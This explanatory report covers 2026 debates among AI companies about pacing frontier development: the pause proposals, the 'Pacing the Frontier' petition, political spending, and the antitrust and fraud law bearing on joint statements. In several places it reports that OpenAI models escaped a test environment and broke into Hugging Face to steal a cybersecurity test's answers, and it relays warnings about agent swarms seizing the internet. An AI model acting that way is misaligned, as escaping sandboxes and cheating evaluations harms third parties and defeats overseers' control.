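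On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by staff members Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent in early 2025. They thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. Anthropic expected to slow down too if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

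Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a joint pause would be hard, because several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheated could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mostly change who was in front. They left open what should trigger a pause, what should end it and who should judge.

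OpenAI had addressed the last question a day earlier in a policy paper, which it announced in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The company wrote that democratic governments must set the rules, and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. On June 8, Altman and Pachocki added in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed".

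The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) presented Anthropic and OpenAI as taking different approaches. The companies disagreed less about who should decide than that suggests, since Anthropic also wanted policymakers and other outsiders involved. But Anthropic started with what rival developers could promise and verify, while OpenAI started with who had the authority to decide.

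They differed more over what they would do themselves. Anthropic made a conditional promise, and OpenAI made none. OpenAI also listed an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals, arguing that people would need such a system's help to make AI safe. Altman and Pachocki believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a news agency report, presented this as a much stronger prediction, that recursive self-improvement would arrive by that date.

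The two companies probably didn't coordinate their statements. OpenAI published its blueprint before Anthropic's essay appeared, and since 2023 it had wanted an international authority modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog. Altman and Pachocki's remark about slowing down came four days after Anthropic's, so Anthropic may have influenced its timing. The companies also shared a motive for speaking then, because both had just filed to sell shares to the public, as Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* noted.

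Within weeks, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each set out a plan for regulating frontier AI, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared the plans. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that would have the power to block a model from the time it was set up. Hassabis preferred a standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by the government, that would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

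By publishing separately, the three men showed readers that they agreed that outsiders should test frontier models but disagreed on who could stop a release. A joint statement could have included only the point about testing. Their agreement was also more convincing because each had explained it in his own way.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*.

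The workers asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development done by AI. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

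A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the total at 1,324 by August 2. Anthropic is far smaller than Google or Meta, so the list overrepresents its staff and can't show how common the signatories' views are across the industry.

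The signatories' seniority was more remarkable. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Meta's leaders had stayed out in 2023, but this time Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division, signed.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. His disclosure gives readers reason to treat the statement partly as OpenAI's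 own position, rather than purely as a spontaneous appeal by staff.

Signatories who added comments had very different ideas of what they were requesting:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.
- Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought it might never be necessary, but wanted the tools ready before a crisis.
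- Grace Atwood of Anthropic did not want less research. To her, slowing down meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.
- Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation partly to find out what "pacing" should mean.

People outside the companies also had to interpret the request. Congressman Josh Gottheimer said he supported the letter because recent escapes by AI models proved that AI needed mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)). The signatories had not asked for mandatory rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified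 level of capability. This definition is reasonable, but Atwood might not accept it.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should heed. The rivals did agree on the need to prepare for a slowdown, but their agreement did not cover whether to have one, when, or on whose orders.

### Who can sign, and who pays

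Shorter, vaguer statements generally let more people sign and commit them to less. Yet the pause letter of March 2023 was longer and more specific than the extinction statement and collected far more signatures, but it lacked support from the companies that would have had to stop work. Support for a request therefore seems to depend more on who bears the burden than on the length of the text.

| Joint text | Request | Company support | Who would bear the cost |
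|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful models for six months | Few signatures from leading AI companies | AI companies |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk a priority | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Nobody in particular |
| DNA statement, June 2026 | Make sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman | DNA sellers |
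| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | Leave developers free to release open-weight models | 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and later OpenAI | Companies that sell only closed models |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support work on tools for pacing | Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google and Meta | Nobody yet |

Four rivals agreed on the DNA statement even though it was specific, because other businesses would have to do the screening. The open-weights letter was also specific, and concerned models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Its signatories even defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

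OpenAI signed even though it had previously warned about distillation, which shows that a company may accept a line it dislikes in order to support the rest of a statement. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. A compromise that Anthropic could sign would probably have left distillation out, and the public would have learned less about the companies' disagreements.

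The petition's vagueness may be honest, since nobody yet knows how to verify that a rival has stopped training, and specifying a method would have implied otherwise. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted it properly researched first. But people who hope the research will never be used can also support a request for it.

The texts in the table are also so vague that, unlike the vaccine makers' pledge, none includes a promise that a signatory could be caught breaking. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down came closer to such a promise, but Anthropic made it alone.

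### Promoting the benefits

AI companies have done most of their advertising under their own names. Microsoft, Meta, Google and others spent more than $473 million on advertisements for AI products in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm MediaRadar cited in Digiday's *Facing ‘AI slop’ and a trust problem*. Each company paid for its own advertisements because it hoped to win customers. Companies and their backers have pooled money to promote friendly laws and public acceptance of data centres, because these help a company's rivals as much as the company itself.

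The largest pool is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in 2025 with commitments of about $100 million. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network was reportedly also paying for a campaign by Build American AI, the nonprofit that promotes data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*).

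That campaign, announced at the end of August 2026, covered Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Build American AI put the cost in the millions of dollars without giving an exact figure. Its representative argued that driving investment away would deprive people of good jobs, and that the "loudest and most extreme voices" should not decide the country's future. But in a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres near their homes.

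In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The same month, the Future of Life Institute began Protect What's Human, an $8 million advertising campaign for regulation (Combs, 2026, *Protect what's human*).

The two super PAC networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose him. Bores lost in June 2026 but said the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

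Many of the rival campaigns' advertisements were about other subjects, so the campaigns did little to expose what each side left out. New York voters could see that wealthy people disagreed about Bores without learning much about his bill.

Super PACs, unlike Build American AI, must report their donors, but their disclosure was still patchy. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog said broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

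OpenAI tried to separate itself from outside political groups in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026). The company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that no outside group spoke for it. It also condemned astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots movement. The legal separation may be complete, but a voter could still reasonably wonder which view would prevail inside OpenAI, because the company says it supports thoughtful regulation while Brockman, its president, funded a network that opposed the legislator who wrote a state AI law.

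Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, and most of what they spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost, according to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The AI super PACs' largest general election bet failed in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that by late October the groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Candidates lose for many reasons, so the results don't show how the advertisements affected opinions about AI.

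Some companies have promoted AI's benefits through training schemes instead. Meta is teaching tradespeople to build data centres, Anthropic is placing young people in nonprofits, and OpenAI and Microsoft are training teachers. Branch sees these schemes as part of one public relations effort. The companies would not have needed to coordinate it, since they are all unpopular. Outsiders can check a training scheme more easily than a slogan, by counting how many graduates find work.

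### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have explained in several ways why AI companies warn about their own products. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would sideline its competitors, a form of regulatory capture. LeCun has made a similar argument. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, told the news agency AFP that Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to soothe public hostility. Others think the warnings advertise the product, because a system that might escape human control must be very capable.

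Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects for a different reason. She argues that lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power are the real dangers and are already here, while the companies keep pointing to distant ones. Even if executives believe their warnings, those warnings could draw attention away from harms that would be easier for lawmakers to address.

The capture theory is best supported where a rule would mainly burden rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Stricter scrutiny of those models would help both companies. Certification could also help them, because large companies already employ the lawyers and security staff needed to get through it.

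Other evidence is less consistent with regulatory capture. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic also supported, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, an exemption that a company trying to keep out small competitors would be unlikely to want.

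Defenders of the companies reply that large technology firms usually play risks down. Nuclear utilities and opioid makers did, and Nvidia and Meta have often dismissed the risks of AI. If frightening people reliably sold AI, Nvidia and Meta would presumably do it too. But each company's message may suit its own business. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and gains when AI spreads quickly, and Meta has given away the weights of many of its models.

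The defenders also point out that the warnings came before the profits. Amodei and Chris Olah wrote a technical paper about accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before they co-founded Anthropic, so they are unlikely to have invented their concern for a stock market listing. The concern could still have benefited them, since both OpenAI and Anthropic attracted staff and early funding partly by promising to be more careful than others.

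The content of a warning rarely shows whether it is also meant as advertising, and Anthropic's June essay, by Favaro and Clark, is an example. Much of it describes how good Claude is. In one test, Claude made a small model's training code 52 times faster, when a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Such figures would impress both a worried citizen and an investor. But Favaro and Clark also admitted, as an advertisement probably would not have, that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity and that one of Claude's research results had not transferred cleanly to full-sized models.

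The timing of the statements is not much help either. The companies spoke about slowing down in the same month that they filed to list their shares, but the proportion of Anthropic's code written by Claude had also risen sharply over the previous year, which could also explain the statements. What the companies say after listing will be more informative, because if Marcus is right, the warnings should fade once they have sold their shares. Internal documents like those that courts forced opioid makers to release would be better still, since they could show whether AI executives give their boards the same estimates of danger that they give the public.

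The companies' conduct is the best evidence available now, and it is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do but would not commit to by itself. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing new models every four to six weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, Altman said that OpenAI had paused training, which delayed it in a close race.

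Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own test, so OpenAI could not easily have kept the incident secret. OpenAI's response is therefore a better test of its sincerity than its disclosure. Several outside experts told Fortune that the break-in may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. By the end of July, OpenAI had not said whether the break-in crossed that threshold. If it let an independent evaluator decide, the public could see whether OpenAI would keep a difficult promise when it did not control the decision.

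## September 2026: rival AI leaders agree in public and are sued for it

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, and on Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei asked them to do so. The heads of three competing companies publicly agreed with him by the end of the day, and four of their customers sued six days later.

### What Amodei proposed and his rivals accepted

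Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

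He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he didn't want them to stop training models.

The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do even if no one else did. Second, frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a ban on uses such as making biological weapons was the most feasible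 of these agreements, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder.

The second step caused the legal trouble, as Amodei had expected. He called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". Huamani reported that he wanted the US government to mediate the companies' talks, "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Elon Musk endorsed the argument, writing "Dario is right", but didn't promise to do anything. Demis Hassabis also agreed publicly the same day. Sam Altman was more specific, calling the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements, but didn't think OpenAI had to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, dates that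 remark to two days after the essay.

Altman and Amodei may have been talking about different things when they seemed to contradict each other about the law. OpenAI can invite evaluators into its offices without asking Anthropic. But if the two companies agree on how fast their models may improve, they are limiting competition, and Amodei thought they needed permission for that. Altman was talking about the work of giving people confidence in AI's safety, and he didn't say in that remark that OpenAI would accept a limit on speed. None of the replies that Huamani or Stan quoted includes a rate, a date or a model that a company would hold back.

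The replies are weaker evidence of danger than four separate warnings would be, because the three men were responding to an essay they had just read. The day after Altman's remark, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Outsiders can learn more from the companies' actions. Embedded evaluators could embarrass the company that lets them in, and OpenAI said it would delay its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety.

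### Suspicion from both directions

President Trump rejected the leaders' warning on September 14, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", and asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He took the apparent cost to them as a sign that something was being hidden from him.

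Other critics thought the companies had too much to gain. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so they could collaborate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf objected to giving an interested party so much power over the pace, whether or not Amodei was sincere.

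Whether a slowdown would help the leader depends on its form. If every company takes an extra three months to test each model, the leader stays ahead and spends less on the race. If they agree on a limit that no model may exceed, the others catch up. Amodei's essay allows for either, though he wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage is a good reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a lone one. A company can also show concern by calling for a joint slowdown, while giving up little unless the others agree.

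### The case against the four companies

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in a case called *Buist v. Anthropic*. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They are asking for a jury trial, an order to stop the alleged agreement, and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

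Their lawyers built the case from press reports and executives' public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They described an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treated Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. They also quoted *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories had mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

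Stan explains that the plaintiffs even treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. This is a harsh reading of a public request for legal permission. If the argument succeeded, companies would learn to ask their lawyers in private and tell the public nothing.

The plaintiffs say subscribers suffer because the products they pay for will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They don't claim the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs accept that any of the four companies may slow down alone, and that all four may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

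As of October 3, the case was still at the complaint stage, and no judge had certified a class, which would let the four subscribers sue on behalf of the other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

### Did the companies agree to anything?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained competition, and that it harmed the plaintiffs.

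Similar behaviour does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that regional phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who said that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Plaintiffs have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a company's internal documents.

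If four AI companies had each studied the Hugging Face incident and slowed down, *Twombly* would protect them. The *Buist* plaintiffs can point to more than parallel decisions. One competitor called for coordination, the others replied approvingly, and some of them had been talking for weeks. The plaintiffs can also cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter asking them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew the others had been asked. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another, because they "gave their adherence to the scheme and participated in it".

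But the distributors had changed their contracts. The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies committed to slowing down or actually slowed down, because saying "Dario is right" isn't participation in a scheme. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since Lehane mentioned talks only with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

One of the best arguments for pacing could hurt the companies in court. Courts look for conduct that would be against a company's interests unless its rivals did the same, because such conduct suggests an agreement. Anthropic had written in June that pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. If it slowed down alongside its rivals, the plaintiffs could quote that statement to argue that its rivals must have given it assurances.

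Airline passengers have twice used executives' public remarks as evidence of collusion, with mixed results. In 2015 they sued American, Delta, Southwest and United, alleging that executives had used investor calls and conferences to reassure one another about "capacity discipline", which meant adding few seats so that fares stayed high. A judge let the case proceed in 2016, and American and Southwest later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. Delta and AirTran defeated a similar suit over baggage fees in 2018, when a federal appeals court decided that the executives' public comments, along with the other evidence, did not prove that the two airlines had agreed to charge for a first checked bag. These cases suggest that the *Buist* plaintiffs have a fair chance of obtaining internal documents but are unlikely to win without them.

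### Is safety a defence?

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the legal test will depend on its kind. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and agreed cuts in output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiffs would want the judge to treat slower improvement as a cut in output. The companies would compare the agreement to a safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

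The companies will have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. Amodei similarly claims that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and that argument could fail in court even if it is true.

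A narrower defence has better prospects. Customers can't easily tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, so a common test could help companies compete on safety. That defence would cover an agreement on how to test, but would be much harder to apply to an agreement about how capable the next model may be.

European regulators have already punished rivals for holding back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Engineers from the companies first met legitimately to develop the equipment, then agreed on tank sizes and fluid consumption so that none of them would clean better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. A regulator would surely notice that the AI companies want to hold back something they consider dangerous, rather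 than something that protects the public. But an AI company would also save money by improving its products more slowly, and the case shows how talks between engineers about a real technical problem can end in an agreement to do less.

The plaintiffs' weakest point is harm. They sued six days after the essay, when nobody could have measured a slowdown. To calculate damages, they would need to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the agreement and what the difference was worth to a monthly subscriber. For a court order, they would need to show only a threatened loss. Even then, the companies could quote Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, two months after the supposed agreement, that "everything is happening faster".

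### Public announcements as messages to rivals

A company can also break the law by proposing an agreement that nobody accepts. Section 1 doesn't cover a failed proposal, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat it as an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act.

The best-known example involves Valassis, which printed coupon booklets for American Sunday newspapers. It had one rival, News America, and the two were in a price war. In July 2004 the chief executive of Valassis told investors on an earnings call that the company would raise its prices and stop pursuing News America's customers, but would return to the price war if News America didn't respond in kind. The FTC accused Valassis of inviting its rival to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Investors had a right to hear about strategy, but the FTC objected that the details were useful mainly to News America.

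European law covers more conduct, because it prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Rivals engage in one when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even if nobody promises anything. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a genuinely public announcement as normally harmless. But if rivals follow one company's announcement with their own, each adjusting to the last, the companies may be using the announcements to reach an understanding. After the Commission raised this concern, 14 container shipping lines agreed in 2016 to change how they announced price increases.

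For AI companies, the test is who can use the information. Amodei's September essay is mostly addressed to governments and the public, who need to know why he thinks AI is dangerous. Anthropic's conditional offer in June is closer in form to the Valassis call, because Anthropic told rivals what they would get in return for restraint. But the offer had an obvious public purpose and gave no details of products or dates. An offer to delay a particular model until March if OpenAI delayed its own would be far riskier.

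### Asking the government together

Rivals have much more freedom when they speak to the government. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*, a case about a coordinated publicity campaign.

The railroads were losing freight to trucks. Twenty-four of them and their association hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to turn the public and legislators against the trucking industry. The firm placed articles and supplied arguments that seemed to come from independent citizens and civic groups. It also helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act and won in the trial court.

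The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It accepted that the campaign was deceptive and that the railroads wanted to hurt their competitors, but held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to people who jointly try to get a law passed or enforced. The Court reasoned that if it did, the government would lose information from the people its decisions affect, and citizens would lose part of their right to petition. The exception is a sham, in which a company uses the government process itself to harm a rival and doesn't care about the result.

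Companies can therefore hide the source of a campaign without breaking antitrust law, as long as they are really seeking legislation. The railroads' campaign was an almost pure example of shared talking points, and its victims had no remedy under the Sherman Act. This rule helps explain why the networks of AI super PACs and the nonprofits that work alongside them can operate as they do.

Two later cases limit the protection. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., publicised their demands for higher fees and refused to take new cases until the city met them. The city gave in within weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers could lobby together for higher fees but couldn't stop work together to get them. Frontier AI companies may likewise ask Congress to require a slowdown, but the request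 won't protect them if they slow down together while they wait for an answer.

The other case, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned a private association that wrote an electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Court held that lobbying a private body didn't count as petitioning the government, even though many local governments routinely turned the code into law. Hassabis' proposed standards body, which AI companies would fund, could run into the same problem if the companies controlled its votes.

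### The tobacco companies' joint statement

Antitrust law concerns competition, but a joint statement can also be illegal because the signatories know it is false.

In December 1953, after newspapers had reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to fund research. One large company, Liggett & Myers, didn't sign.

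The companies signed this statement publicly, so readers knew who was speaking and what they sold, but not what the companies had learned in private. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had surveyed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Over the following decades the companies learned much more but kept telling the public that the question was open. They used the research organisation they had promised in 1954 to support that message.

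The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress had written with organised crime in mind. The government had to show that the companies worked together in a continuing enterprise and repeatedly used the mail or broadcasts to commit fraud. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and second-hand smoke. She left Liggett out of her orders because it had broken with the others in the 1990s by admitting that smoking causes disease and handing over documents. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. It rejected the companies' argument that their right to petition the government protected them, because that right doesn't cover deliberate falsehoods.

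The case took seven years and depended on millions of pages of internal documents. The companies began publishing court-ordered corrections in November 2017, more than 63 years after the Frank Statement.

An honest mistake isn't fraud, so AI companies could agree on a mistaken claim about jobs or extinction without breaking this law. They would be at risk if they jointly assured the public that their models couldn't escape from test environments while their engineers were reporting escapes. Executives could also commit fraud by exaggerating, for example by telling investors that their model was dangerously powerful when they didn't believe it. In either case, a court would compare the public statement with what the company knew at the time, and the agreement with rivals would make the lie a conspiracy.

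### The five degrees of coordination under these rules

| Degree | Usual position in US law | What would create a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and data | Lawful if they help people compare products or deal with threats | Exchanging prices, release dates or plans for future models, or writing a definition to shut out a rival |
| Open joint statement | Protected if it asks the government for something | A promise to limit products, or a claim the signatories know to be false |
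| Common talking points | Outside antitrust law if the goal is legislation, as in *Noerr* | Paying people to recommend a product without telling the audience |
| Pooled advertising | Lawful if it promotes the industry and each company can still advertise alone | An agreement not to advertise against one another, or deceptive claims to customers |
| Agreed silence | Risky if it concerns something customers would use to choose | Hiding a difference in safety or quality between rival products |

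The legal risk of each degree of coordination doesn't match how much it misleads the public. Shared talking points are among the safest forms of coordination under antitrust law when they are part of a political campaign. FTC rules require influencers to disclose when they are paid to recommend a product, but a post praising data centres or attacking a regulation is closer to political speech. The FTC had trouble distinguishing commercial from political speech in 1999, when it declined to act on the nuclear industry's advertisements.

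The law is most useful against agreements to withhold information. In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles. Among other things, the carmakers had agreed not to advertise how much of a scrapped car could be recycled, or how much recycled material went into a new one. The Commission concluded that they wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, because buyers' interest would have put pressure on manufacturers to do more than the law required. A regulator could make nearly the same argument if AI companies agreed not to publish how often their agents broke out of tests.

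American courts might be slower to condemn such agreements. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dentists' association's restrictions on advertising about discounts and quality without examining their effects more closely, because patients can't easily check such claims and the restrictions might have prevented deception. AI companies could use that reasoning to defend an agreement not to call any model "safe" without an independent test, or an agreement to withhold details of a security flaw until engineers had repaired it. Neither agreement would stop a company from reporting bad news about its own products.

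### A waiver, and who could grant one

Amodei asked the government for a waiver, but officials have limited power to grant one. The FTC and the Justice Department can promise not to sue, but they can't stop private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, from suing. Only Congress can create a new exemption that binds the courts.

The agencies had also withdrawn the relevant guidance by the time the companies needed it, and in 2026 they were reviewing what to put in its place. Under their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, withdrawn in December 2024, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent organisations could do comparable work. An older health care policy, withdrawn in 2023, had protected surveys in which a third party collected data at least three months old from five or more providers, with none accounting for more than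 25% of any figure. Restoring the old thresholds would do little for frontier AI, because if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work together, few comparable developers are left outside.

Some lawyers think the uncertainty is harmful. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even when collaboration is demonstrably beneficial. He wants US policy to accommodate such work without abandoning the core principles of competition law. A Lawfare contributor argued in March 2026 that both real and perceived uncertainty discourage this collaboration, and later cited the coordinated pause as the clearest example.

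There is evidence against this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had been sharing information about threats since 2025, and Altman said OpenAI didn't need an exemption to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Hawley's fear of collusion is reasonable too, because people who meet to discuss when a model is safe to release will find it hard not to learn when their rivals plan to release one.

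The two sides are partly arguing about different activities, as Amodei and Altman were. Companies already have good legal grounds for exchanging incident reports and test methods, so they mainly need clear guidance on those. Agreeing to limit the pace of progress is legally dangerous, and the arguments for and against an exemption are both strongest there.

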